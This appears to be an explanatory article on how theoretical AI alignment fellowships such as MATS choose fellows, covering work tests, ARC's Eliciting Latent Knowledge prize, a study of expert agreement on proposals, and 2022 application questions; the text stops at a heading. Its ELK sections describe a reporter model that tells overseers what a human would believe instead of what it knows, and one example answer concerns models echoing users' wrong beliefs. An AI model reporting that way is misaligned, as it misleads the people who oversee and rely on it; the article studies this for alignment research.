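# Work tests and selection problems for theoretical AI alignment fellowships

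## What theoretical fellowships look for and how an application runs

A theoretical AI alignment fellowship is a paid research post, usually ten or twelve weeks long, for people who want to work on the mathematics and philosophy of making AI systems do what people intend. Each fellow has a mentor, an established researcher who helps decide the topic and meets the fellow about once a week. The mentor usually has the main say in selecting the fellow.

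The best-documented programme is MATS. It began in late 2021 as SERI MATS, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. The programme reports 631 alumni. Theory is one of its seven tracks, or broad research areas. Within a track, people apply to streams, which are groups of fellows under one mentor or team, each with its own research agenda and often its own selection process.

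### What fellows do

Much of the theory work is called agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals, optimisation and trust are. MATS describes the methods of its theory track as largely "paper, pen, and proof". Dovetail (2025), a small agent-foundations group with its own ten-week fellowship, says in its call for applicants that fellows look for useful formal definitions, prove theorems about them and explain the results to other people. One suggested project starts from a published proof that any policy able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment. The fellow would look for a more plausible set of goals that gives the same result. Other suggestions need no new theorem, such as an explainer for Brudno's theorem (on the complexity of trajectories in dynamical systems) or a literature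 review on when utility functions and reinforcement learning rewards are compatible ways of expressing what an agent wants.

Conceptual alignment research relies mainly on argument, with little or no experiment. A fellow might criticise an alignment method that nobody can test yet, or describe a way advanced AI could go wrong. Fellows in one MATS stream study what makes something a moral patient (a being whose interests count morally) and how anyone could tell whether an AI system is one.

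The two are not sharply separated. Abram Demski's MATS stream studies the conditions under which people can justifiably trust AI systems, and Demski describes an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, so being very weak in either lowers the overall fit. Someone with deep philosophy and almost no mathematics could be an acceptable fit but would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs, while a strong mathematician without philosophy might not see which assumptions and theorems are worth having. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley non-profit that works on mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, asks mainly for a strong mathematical background.

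MATS expects fellows to work 40 hours a week for twelve weeks and promises them at least an hour a week with their mentor, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Demski adds a two-hour group meeting and aims to settle each fellow's topic by week two. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan around the middle of the program and present their work at a symposium at the end.

This is very little time for theory. Dovetail estimates that newcomers need about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how the concepts apply to the research problems, which leaves four of its ten weeks. It says results in its area seem to take longer than ten weeks, but it still asks for a write-up at the end as good practice. MATS also expects many theory fellows to keep refining their results after the programme. So a mentor may still not know by the end of a fellowship whether the research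 was any good, but has to choose the fellows months earlier.

### Why mentors find it hard to choose

Applicants in experimental alignment can often test an idea by training a small model, but theoretical work mostly lacks this check. Alex Altair, an agent-foundations researcher, writes in *Agent foundations* that it is hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to the work.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work can be judged by whether it moves a number up or down, and ordinary science can be checked with experiments and formal methods such as proof. Conceptual research, in Carlsmith's sense, can't be checked in these ways at the time someone must judge it, so the judge can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith argues that people have a fairly weak record at this, and experts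 still disagree about which existing alignment research is good. A mentor's grade on a conceptual answer in a fellowship application may therefore partly reflect the mentor's school of thought.

Carlsmith concedes in the same essay that philosophers often agree reasonably well on what counts as top-quality work even while they disagree about the answers. If that carries over to alignment, a mentor can grade an argument without knowing whether its conclusion is true. Carlsmith thinks even this level of disagreement is reason for pessimism, but the question in the essay is whether people could safely hand alignment research to AI systems, which is a more demanding use of a grade than choosing a fellow.

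Mathematical work is partly easier to evaluate, since people are decent at telling whether a proof is correct, but they are much worse at telling whether the theorem is about the right thing. Dovetail calls nearly all its ideas "pre-mathematical", because the first part of the job is to translate them into a suitable formalism, and Carlsmith lists attempts to formalise agency among the examples of conceptual research. Choosing what to work on is even harder to grade. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) lists steering research between directions among the tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Yet many mentors most want applicants with good judgement about what to work on, usually called research taste.

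Theoretical fellowships also cannot rely much on applicants' track records. Dovetail tells its applicants, who range from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, that "No one is an expert in agent foundations", and it looks for mathematical maturity instead of knowledge of the field. Strong candidates for the MATS theory track have come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, physics, formal philosophy and economic theory, so any publications they have show ability in another subject.

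Fellowships also have few places. A MATS round has about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), so a typical mentor takes one or two. Dovetail planned for a group of roughly four to six. With so few fellows, one bad choice can use up most of the time a mentor has that season.

### How MATS applications changed

For summer 2022, SERI MATS asked each mentor for a set of questions sufficient to select candidates they would be happy to mentor. People could apply to several mentors but had to answer each one's questions. Those selected spent four weeks reading part-time, then two weeks on a research sprint with the mentor to test fit. If all went well, they then began the eight-week programme in Berkeley. A commenter on the announcement objected that this process would put off careful people, since an undergraduate who failed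 the sprint would lose a summer. The commenter suggested several shorter sprints with different mentors, as in doctoral programmes that rotate students between laboratories.

By the winter 2022 round, there were 17 mentors, and people applied to streams. SERI MATS (2022) told applicants that it would judge them on their answers and prior research experience. It said the questions could be quite hard and that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones. People could also apply with their own research proposal, but SERI MATS expected that route to be more selective.

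This arrangement was still in place for summer 2025, when MATS (2025) used a general application form but had each mentor review applications independently, primarily on answers to mentor questions and relevant research experience. MATS centralised part of the review for winter 2026, and summer 2026 was the first round with a full central review, according to its analysis of its own selection data (MATS, 2026). In that round, a language model screened the first forms and scored the materials of those who passed, and the streams reviewed and ranked only the applicants who came through the central review. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds, before and after the partial change in winter 2026, so it is hard to see an effect of that change on the quality of fellows.

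MATS now runs three fellowships a year. The most recent application round, for the fellowship that starts in January 2027, had the following stages, as MATS sets them out:

1. A general application, due in early September, with the applicant's background, two references, two long answers of about 200 to 600 words, a 20-minute reasoning test and, for some tracks, a few further questions.
2. Central evaluations. Applicants to the empirical track take one or two standard tests of research taste and technical skill, and those who pass go on to apply to streams. Applicants to every other track, theory included, go straight to the streams and answer their questions. Most of these want short responses, though some streams ask for a longer research proposal.
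3. Mentor review in October and early November. Mentors read the applications to their streams, often add an interview or a work test, and rank the people they want. Applicants rank the streams too, and MATS matches the two sets of rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer.

Applicants may not use a language model for any writing unless a form or test explicitly allows it. MATS says it ultimately selects about 4–7% of applicants.

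Centralisation has changed less for theorists than it might seem. Applicants face an initial filter, but much of the selection still depends on the mentor's questions and the mentor's reading of the answers, as it did in 2022. An applicant who won a place in an OpenAI stream for autumn 2026 had the impression that a stream essay was the main reason for the interview (*My MATS 11.0 application experience*, 2026). This is one successful applicant's guess about a stream that was not purely theoretical, but it is consistent with how the selection process is designed.

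### Four kinds of task

In a retrospective on its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS says that it selects for depth, breadth and taste. Depth means command of one specialist field and the technical ability to add to it. Breadth means familiarity with the wider landscape and a large stock of useful tools. Taste means good judgement about which questions, hypotheses and assumptions to pursue, and when to drop a line of research. No single task covers all three. The tasks mentors have set fall into four main kinds.

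An essay question asks the applicant for a written assessment of a claim, a proposal or an open problem. It is meant to test conceptual judgement, specifically whether the applicant can find the assumption that an argument depends on and say what would follow if it were false. Essay questions are easy to write, but Carlsmith's worry applies to them most, because two competent mentors may disagree about the same answer and fluent prose can hide a weak idea.

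A mathematics problem tests formal reasoning, the ability to prove things or calculate correctly in an unfamiliar setting. Its great advantage is that the grader can check the answer. But a well-posed problem is already formalised, and formalising is a large part of the job in agent foundations, so Demski's strong mathematician without philosophy could score full marks. Some mentors therefore leave the problem partly unstated so that the applicant has to choose the definitions, though this makes the answer harder to mark.

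In a distillation, the applicant explains an existing paper or argument clearly to someone who has not followed it. This tests how well they understand the material and how well they can explain it. Both the applicant and the reader soon notice which steps the applicant only half understood. Distillation is also real work in this field. Dovetail, for example, has requested an account of Brudno's theorem. But a mentor learns little from a distillation about whether the applicant has ideas of their own.

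A small research project is the selection task most like the fellowship itself. The applicant chooses a question, works on it for some hours or days, and writes up the results, so the task tests both research taste and the skill to act on it. Neel Nanda, who mentors in interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), sets such a project in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*. He asks for a hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and a clear write-up, and hopes to learn something new from the result. Some interpretability experiments can finish in an afternoon, but theorists seldom get results that fast. Dovetail instead asks for a written project proposal, which tests the choice of problem and the plan but little of the execution.

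Projects and distillations are work tests in the usual sense because they resemble the job. Essay questions and set problems resemble it less, so a mentor who uses them is assuming that the ability they test carries over to the job.

### How to tell whether a test works

Three statistical terms come up whenever somebody tries to check that bet.

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts later performance. It is usually measured by a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Suppose eight people take a test and score 1 through 8. A fellowship admits all of them, and at the end their mentors rate them, in order of test score, 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 8, 5 and 7. The correlation is 0.83, far higher than anyone should expect from a real selection test.

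AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that an applicant picked at random from those chosen scored higher than one picked at random from those rejected, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a mentor chooses two applicants, who scored 9 and 6, and rejects three, who scored 7, 5 and 4. The 9 is higher than all three rejected scores and the 6 is higher than two of them, so the chosen applicant scored higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.83. AUC measures how well the test agrees with the mentor's choices. It is evidence of predictive validity only if the mentor chose well, because a test can also have a high AUC if it has the same blind spots as the mentor.

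Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when only people who already passed a filter are measured. If the fellowship in the earlier example admits only the top four of the eight test-takers, their scores are 5, 6, 7 and 8, their later ratings are 6, 8, 5 and 7, and the correlation between scores and ratings is zero. The test was useful because it kept out the four weakest people, but an analyst who saw only the fellows would call it worthless. Fellowships nearly always have this problem, because nobody rates the research of the people they turned away.

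AUC has a similar problem. The composite score that MATS gave empirical applicants in summer 2026 had an AUC of 0.82 over the whole pool and 0.68 among those who had reached the mentors. The higher figure is partly circular, since a low composite score could itself stop an applicant from reaching the mentors.

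## The Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize: open proposals judged by counterexample

In early 2022 ARC offered cash prizes for proposed solutions to a problem it had not managed to solve. The problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is how to get an AI to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. Anyone could enter, and winners got money instead of a research post, so this was not a fellowship application. But like a mentor grading essays, ARC had to judge about two hundred attempts at a question with no known answer, and it told entrants in advance how it would do so.

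### The diamond in the vault

ARC's technical report on ELK illustrates the problem with a vault that contains a diamond. An AI system protects the diamond by operating the vault's doors and machinery. The system includes a predictor, a neural network that forecasts what the security camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The owner picks actions for which the forecast still shows the diamond.

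Suppose one sequence of actions lets a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. To forecast the video accurately, the predictor may need to represent the thief, the photograph and the empty vault internally, while the owner sees only a video of a diamond. The information that the diamond is gone is latent knowledge, because it is inside the predictor but not in any of its outputs.

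A natural fix is to train a second network, the reporter, which takes in the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. The owner trains it on scenes where the right answer is clear. Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator bases its answer on the part of the predictor's internal state that tracks the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever the person is right, but in the scene with the photograph, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

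More training data of the same kind doesn't help, because a person has to label it. If the photograph fools the owner, the owner's label will be wrong, and the human simulator will match it better than the direct translator. Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes the same difficulty for chatbots. If the truth and the questioner's beliefs coincide throughout training, training rewards the AI equally for reporting either.

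### What ARC paid for

ARC wanted a training strategy that works in the worst case, meaning one to which it could find no counterexample. For every strategy it had thought of, it could describe a situation in which the trained model would give plainly wrong answers despite having the information to answer correctly. ARC counted these situations as counterexamples even though it accepted that they might never come up in practice.

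Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal earned $5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had already described. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered before, if the proposal seemed promising enough or if breaking it took a new idea. It offered amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew, and for proposals that included a new counterexample or clarified some other aspect of the problem.

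The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first evaluated the 30 proposals, from 25 people, that arrived before 14 January. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists seven awards of $5,000 to $20,000, worth $70,000 in total. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. About one in six proposals won a prize, and the average prize was about $7,800. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000.

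It is less clear how far ARC used the contest for hiring. The rules gave its purpose as helping people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and ARC did not offer winners a job. But in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, encouraged others to enter and reported ARC's concern that potentially good hires were ruling themselves out because they overestimated the experience they needed. One first-round winner, Jacob Hilton, later joined ARC, though a single case doesn't show that the prize was the reason. So ARC was thinking about recruitment, but the contest was not a hiring test in the way that a prize at ALTER, an Israeli AI safety non-profit, was. ALTER's organiser said in *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* that hiring was the main reason for the prize, and would not promise entrants any guidance, partly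 in order to find people who could work without much of it.

### How ARC judged a proposal

ARC describes its research method as a game between a builder, who proposes strategies, and a breaker, who looks for cases in which they fail. In the contest the entrant was the builder and ARC was the breaker. A round of the game went like this:

1. The entrant describes a training strategy precisely enough that ARC could see how to implement it. A vaguer idea was acceptable if the entrant also gave a counterexample that ruled out the whole category.
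2. ARC looks for a test case, meaning a concrete way the world could be in which the strategy produces a reporter that gives wrong answers.
3. If a case that ARC has already described is enough to break the strategy, the proposal misses the $5,000 bar. If ARC has to add something new to the case, the proposal clears the bar, even though it is now broken too.
4. ARC may publish the idea along with the new counterexample, and later entrants then have to handle that counterexample as well.

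A proposal could therefore win even if it failed. This is sensible for an unsolved problem, because nearly every proposal will turn out to be wrong and graders need a way to distinguish instructive failures from familiar ones.

To state its counterexamples exactly, ARC imagined that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities that can be used to infer what is hidden from what is visible. It then listed nine features that the two networks might have. For example, the mapping between them may be arbitrarily complex and may take arbitrarily much computation. The human's network may be far simpler than the predictor's. Someone may have tampered with the vault so thoroughly that no later action would reveal it, perhaps by cutting off the camera and feeding the owner a convincing simulation. A new proposal had to work when all nine features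 held at once, or include an argument that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with each other.

Here is how a simple proposal fares. An entrant notices that the human simulator has a lot to do, since it must reproduce a person's whole chain of reasoning about the video, whereas the direct translator only has to look up one fact. The entrant therefore proposes a penalty for computation. Training will choose the reporter with the lowest value of

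E + λT

where E is the number of training questions the reporter gets wrong, T is the number of computing steps it uses, and λ is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that the direct translator needs 10 steps and the human simulator needs 1,000. Both answer every training question correctly, so E is zero for both. Their totals are 10λ and 1,000λ, and training picks the direct translator, as the entrant hoped.

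The breaker replies with a different world, in which the predictor has no single variable for the diamond. It tracks an enormous number of particles, and whether there is a diamond in the vault depends on a large share of them. The direct translator now needs a million steps, while the human simulator still needs 1,000 because the person's reasoning about the video has not changed. Training therefore produces the human simulator for every positive λ, so adjusting the penalty does not help.

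Both parts of this reply were on ARC's list, which allowed direct translation to require arbitrarily large amounts of computation while human simulation continued to require little. The proposal would have earned nothing under the main rule. But ARC deliberately left a gap in the list. It assumed that a human questioner could not think of questions that would force the human simulator into hard reasoning, and added that an entrant might find some trick for generating them. If the trick pushed the simulator above a million steps, the penalty would have worked again in this world, ARC would have needed a new counterexample, and the entrant would have qualified for at least $5,000.

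### What the standard settles and what it leaves to judgement

The main advantage of this standard is that asking whether a known case breaks a proposal is much narrower than asking whether the idea is any good. Entrants could check their work against a public list of cases before submitting it, and ARC could tell an unsuccessful entrant exactly which case defeated the proposal. If ARC got this wrong, the entrant could point to the step where the counterexample failed. Carlsmith's worry that experts disagree about which alignment research is good applies less here, since two people with opposite views of the field can still agree that a penalty on computation picks the wrong reporter in the particle world.

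It also seems to have made the contest easier to enter. Karnofsky's post recommends ELK because it requires a single move and counter-move, with examples of both, instead of a solution to an overwhelming problem. The AI Alignment Prize, an earlier contest for alignment research in general, drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds, according to LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. Its organisers blamed a lack of prestige and the time the contest took them. The ELK prize drew more entries than all four rounds together, although it also paid well.

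But someone still had to decide whether an old counterexample covered a new idea. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one entrant posted two sketches that ARC thought it had already answered, so that ARC could explain why. One was to force the AI to keep its concepts compatible with human ones. A sketch like this can be read in several ways, and a counterexample may defeat only some of those readings. ARC admitted that the rules were not fully precise and that it awarded prizes at its discretion.

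ARC's opinions about the problem also affected how it judged proposals. It suspected that better data alone could not solve ELK and that a solution would have to use the model's internal structure, so it held proposals that penalised only the model's behaviour to a higher standard. ARC may well have been right, but entrants who disagreed had more to prove. Because of the worst-case rule, a strategy that would work on every AI system anyone is likely to build could still fail in an imagined world, and under the main rule it then earned no more than a strategy that would never work. A bad strategy could also survive because the breaker had not thought hard enough.

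The counterexample standard works least well when an entry doesn't propose a training strategy. Suppose an entrant argues that the owner's question has no definite translation, because nothing in the predictor's world model corresponds to "the diamond", and that people should work on a different problem. If this is correct, it might be more valuable than any of the training strategies, but it gives the breaker no strategy to find a counterexample to. ARC could reward a proposal that clarified another aspect of the problem, but it then went back to grading by overall impression, much like a mentor reading an essay. This is a serious gap for agent foundations, where finding the right formulation is often most of the work.

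A fellowship that copied the standard would face two further difficulties. ARC could add counterexamples to its list during the contest, so an idea that qualified in January might not have qualified in February. That is reasonable for a research prize, since ARC had no need to pay for the same idea twice, but it would be unfair to applicants, so a mentor would have to keep the same list for the whole round. Mentors also have to judge people, while ARC was mainly judging ideas, and few applicants will calculate for a mentor how much of an idea they owe to someone else. The winner of an earlier ELK prize did so in the comments on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, estimating that the winning idea would have been about half as likely without a comment by another entrant, Scott Viteri, and proposing to give Viteri 25% of the money. This share is based on the Shapley value, a formula from game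 theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first, because nobody is there to use it, and half the value if it comes second, so the average is a quarter.

Later in 2022, ELK appeared in the application questions for SERI MATS, where mentors had to grade written answers about it.

### How often experts agree about a proposal

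When no counterexample settles the matter, the grade depends on who reads the proposal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experienced safety researchers agree on which of two research proposals they prefer. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, which were for experiments, so the results may not carry over exactly to essays by people who want to do theory. But the task was close to a mentor's, because the researchers had to grade the ideas as if choosing projects for the next group of fellows.

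Ten researchers from MATS and Constellation, an AI safety research centre, took part, with between six months and four years of experience. There were 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and four researchers read each one. Each reader gave the proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea at the level of a full-time alignment researcher) and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal, and one commenter on *TASTE* thought this was too little time to form a considered opinion.

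Baig and colleagues built the test from pairs of proposals. They kept a pair only if one researcher, after the discussion, was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the expert label, so each label is one person's opinion rather than a consensus. Baig and colleagues also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and one researcher labeled 38 of them.

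To estimate how well a human would do on the test, they compared each label with the scores of researchers who had read the same proposals but had not discussed them with the person who set the label. These agreed with the label on 77% of the 85 pairs that did not end in a tie. The figure depends somewhat on which pairs the ten-pair limit happened to remove, and other choices would have given anything from 70% to 82%. It also depends heavily on the filtering:

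| Preferences compared with those of other researchers | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs (strong confidence, after discussion, at least two points apart) | 77% |

Guessing would give 50%, so before anyone filtered the data, knowing which of two proposals one researcher preferred barely helped predict which one another would prefer.

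AI models did worse than the researchers on the final test. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions to ignore this. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals written for different questions. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the models are hard to rank. But none came close to 77%, which matters for fellowships because MATS now uses a language model to score applicants' materials.

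The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the person who set each label had talked it over with a colleague. A co-author conceded in the comments on *TASTE* that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers do after a discussion.

For a mentor who grades alone, 77% agreement means that a different reader would reverse roughly one in four clear preferences. The mentor's accuracy is a different number. To estimate it, suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two graders each pick it independently with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 77% then corresponds to a p of about 0.87, and agreement of 53% to about 0.62. These estimates are probably too high, since graders who trained in the same place tend to make the same mistakes, and shared mistakes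 also count as agreement.

Most decisions in a fellowship round are close. In the *TASTE* data, 72% of all scores were a 2 or a 3, and applicants near the cut-off are likely to be bunched together in the same way. For these applicants, the lower figure is the better guide, and the result may depend largely on which mentor read the application.

A second reader seems to help only if the two readers discuss the proposal. When Baig and colleagues averaged confident researchers' scores from before the discussion with those of their partners, agreement with outsiders was 57%, no better than the 59% for the confident researchers alone. After the two had talked, it was 68%. Each figure comes from only 44 to 70 comparisons, so some of the difference may be chance, but the causes of disagreement make a real improvement plausible. In 17% of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal,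 and in another 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. A short conversation can correct both problems. In 23% they had different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. A programme can reduce disagreement about weights by fixing them before anyone reads an application, but it can't settle in advance which technique will work.

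## Short essay questions in the 2022 MATS application

SERI MATS had six mentors for summer 2022. Daniel Paleka answered the questions set by three of them, Alex Gray, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong, and won a place. He published his application, including the questions, on 30 May 2022 as *My SERI MATS Application*. All three mentors wanted short written answers, but their questions tested quite different abilities.

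Mentor time was the organisers' main constraint, and they wrote in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) that they would rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admit a weak one. Narrow questions suit that policy. They can turn away good people whose strengths lie elsewhere, but this matters less if those who pass are reliably good.

### Alex Gray's chain of questions

Gray first asked the applicant to pick a risk that might be present in future systems built on very large language models, and to describe it in their own terms. Everything after that depended on the choice. The applicant had to explain:

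1. why the risk could matter a great deal in very capable systems;
2. how to induce or demonstrate the failure in a model available at the time, such as GPT-2;
3. what benchmark or other measure would track progress on it;
4. how to spend $10,000 on data that would help research on it straight away;
5. what technique, realistic for current models, would improve the score on the proposed measure.

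Suppose an applicant picks the risk that models will tell people what they already believe. To demonstrate it, they could ask a model each factual question twice, once plainly and once after the user has stated a wrong answer, and measure how often the model switches to the user's answer. At $15 an hour, the rate Paleka assumed, $10,000 pays for about 670 hours of work, enough for about 4,000 questions at ten minutes each. Their technique could be to train the model to give the same answer to both versions.

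Each step follows from the one before, but the third contains a mistake. A model could get a perfect score by ignoring whatever the user says about the answer, even when the user is right and the model would otherwise be wrong. A careful applicant notices this when they reach the technique and goes back to add questions where the user is right.

A mentor can check these links without agreeing that the risk is important. The second link is probably the hardest, because some failures of very capable systems can't occur in a model as weak as GPT-2. For those failures, the applicant needs a substitute and has to say what it leaves out. Paleka conceded at the end of the answer that a better score on the proposed benchmark would not solve the chosen risk, only make it clearer whether the risk was important. An applicant who points out this gap in the chain has at least followed the argument to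 the end.

The form is a much weaker test of how well applicants choose a risk. An applicant can pick a dull risk because it is easy to measure and still answer the other five parts flawlessly.

### Leo Gao's questions about ELK

Both of Gao's questions were about ELK and required close reading. Gao had argued in a post that solving the worst case requires a prior with finite support, and asked applicants what such a prior would imply.

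A prior gives each candidate reporter a probability before any training data comes in. It has finite support if only finitely many candidates have a probability above zero. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by how well that candidate predicts the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A candidate that starts at zero therefore stays at zero however much data there is, even if it is the truthful reporter. If the truthful reporter starts above zero, the data still have to rule out every untruthful candidate.

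Paleka's answer covered both problems. In a later footnote, Paleka said the first was very similar to what Gao's post already discussed. A weakness of this kind of question is that a mentor can't easily tell whether the applicant worked out an implication or remembered it.

The second question was why it doesn't work to penalise a reporter for being similar to human simulators. Gao mentioned similar answers on unseen data and similar weights, and a good answer has to treat these separately. If you swap two hidden units in a neural network along with all their connections, the weights change but every output stays the same, so a copy of the human simulator can escape a penalty on similar weights. A penalty on similar answers fails because there are many possible human simulators, and training can satisfy the penalty by finding one that imitates a slightly different person.

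ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the report that Gao's question refers to, considers a series of strategies for pushing models towards honest answers and argues that they are all insufficient. Gao could therefore compare answers with a definite argument, which makes grading quicker and more consistent. But the question favours people who already know this literature. A strong mathematician who had first heard of ELK that week would be at a disadvantage, and their answer would be weak evidence of how well they would do after a month of reading.

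### Stuart Armstrong's classifier problem

Armstrong's questions required almost no background in alignment. They came out of research on concept extrapolation, which the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes as extending an AI's concepts sensibly to different situations.

The applicant has two labelled sets of images, H and L, which could be huskies and lions, and a large unlabelled set, U. Several classifiers already separate H from L better than chance, each giving an image a score between 0 (H) and 1 (L). The first problem is to define, without a list of features, a new classifier that also separates H from L but is "independent" of the others, in the sense that it uses different features. In the second problem, the earlier classifiers are black boxes and the applicant has to train the new one as a neural network. The applicant must say what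 loss function captures the definition, whether gradient descent can minimise it using batches of images, and whether access to the insides of the earlier classifiers would make any difference. Armstrong suggested about 500 words for each problem and said there was not necessarily a canonical solution.

A small example shows what the answers can reveal. Every labelled husky stands on snow and every labelled lion on grass, so animal and background agree in all labelled images. The existing classifier has learned the background. The new one ought to learn the animal, and only the unlabelled images can show that the two features differ. Here are two possible unlabelled sets of 100 images:

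| Image | Balanced set | Unbalanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Husky on snow | 25 | 40 |
| Husky on grass | 25 | 10 |
| Lion on snow | 25 | 10 |
| Lion on grass | 25 | 40 |

A weak answer would be to retrain the network from a different random start or to require different weights. Armstrong considers both ideas in *Different way classifiers can be diverse*. Different starting points will probably lead to the same easy feature, such as white versus yellow-brown, and two networks with different weights may compute the same colour classification in different ways. Requiring different weights is the same mistake as penalising similar weights in Gao's question.

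A sound answer defines independence by what the classifiers do on U. Armstrong's post has a version of this, in which knowing one classifier's output on an unlabelled image reveals nothing about the other's. A simple way to approximate it is to ask for uncorrelated scores, by choosing the network with the lowest value of

E + μr²

where E is the error on the labelled images, r is the correlation between the new scores and the old ones on U, and μ is a positive number that sets the size of the penalty. The correlation changes smoothly with the new scores, so gradient descent can reduce it. The old classifier can remain a black box, since the calculation needs only its outputs. Batches have to be reasonably large, because two unrelated classifiers have an average squared correlation of 0.1 on a batch of 11 images.

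When two yes-or-no features each split the images in half, their correlation is 2a − 1, where a is the share of images on which they agree. In the balanced set, animal and background agree on 50 of 100 images, so the correlation is 0 and the animal classifier passes. In the unbalanced set they agree on 80, so the correlation is 0.6 and a rule requiring uncorrelated scores rejects the right classifier. To satisfy the rule, the network would have to disagree with the background on 30 more images. It would therefore misclassify 30 images of huskies on snow or lions on grass, the kinds of image it was trained on.

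A strong answer would notice that the definition relies on the two features being unrelated in U. It might also notice that a penalty is less restrictive than a strict rule. The penalty is 0.36μ for the animal classifier and μ for a plain copy of the background classifier, so the animal classifier is still preferred if those are the only two options.

They are not the only two, however. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that a classifier can satisfy a measure based on scores by reversing the order of the scores within each class. Suppose the old classifier gives backgrounds scores of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, from snowiest to grassiest. Each score is equally common, and both animals have the same spread of scores on a given background. A new classifier gives those backgrounds 0.4, 0, 1 and 0.6. It still uses only the background, and with 0.5 as the dividing line it sorts every labelled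 image correctly. Its correlation with the old scores is about 0.38. In the unbalanced set, a classifier that gives every husky 0 and every lion 1 has a correlation of about 0.50 with the old scores, so the penalty favours the classifier with reversed scores.

A balanced set doesn't remove every problem either. Armstrong wants each classifier to be distinct from anything that could be constructed from all the others, and checking one pair at a time can't guarantee this. Suppose three classifiers use three features that are balanced and unrelated on U, and a fourth outputs "lion" exactly when an odd number of the three do. All three output "lion" on labelled lions and none do on labelled huskies, so the fourth is always right on the labelled data. On U it has zero correlation with each of the other three, even though it uses no new feature.

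The assumption about U also matters in real experiments. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues tested two methods of this kind in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023). In one experiment, each picture combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or truck. Zeros always appeared with cars in the labelled data, and the researchers varied how often this happened in the unlabelled data. Training classifiers to be independent worked best when the two features agreed on half of the unlabelled pictures, while training them to disagree as much as possible worked best when the features never agreed. At other levels of agreement, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Armstrong's question allowed for any number of classifiers, but Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from training more than two.

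The company Aligned AI turned the problem into a public test in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Its images show smiling or unsmiling faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across them. The expression and the word always match in the labelled images, and the task is to learn one classifier for the expression and another for the word. The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images in which the two conflict, so the sets in the table have mix rates of 50% and 20%. Aligned AI's own method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, on a scale where mostly random behaviour can reach 0.75. So although unbalanced sets are difficult for the simple definition, other methods can handle them.

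One alternative, suggested by a commenter on the Aligned AI post, is simple enough to fit in an application. It starts by sorting the unlabelled images into four clusters. Two of them will resemble the labelled sets, and the other two can be paired with those in two ways, which gives the two classifiers. The clusters don't have to be the same size, so this could work on the unbalanced set, provided the images cluster by animal and background and not by something like daylight. Someone still has to say which classifier they wanted, but one labelled picture of a husky on grass is enough to settle it.

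Armstrong's set is the best of the three for testing whether an applicant can turn a vague notion into a definition. It is also fairly easy to grade, since a mentor can try the definition on a table like the one above. Mentors may still disagree about how much credit to give a definition that fails in an interesting way.

### What Paleka corrected afterwards

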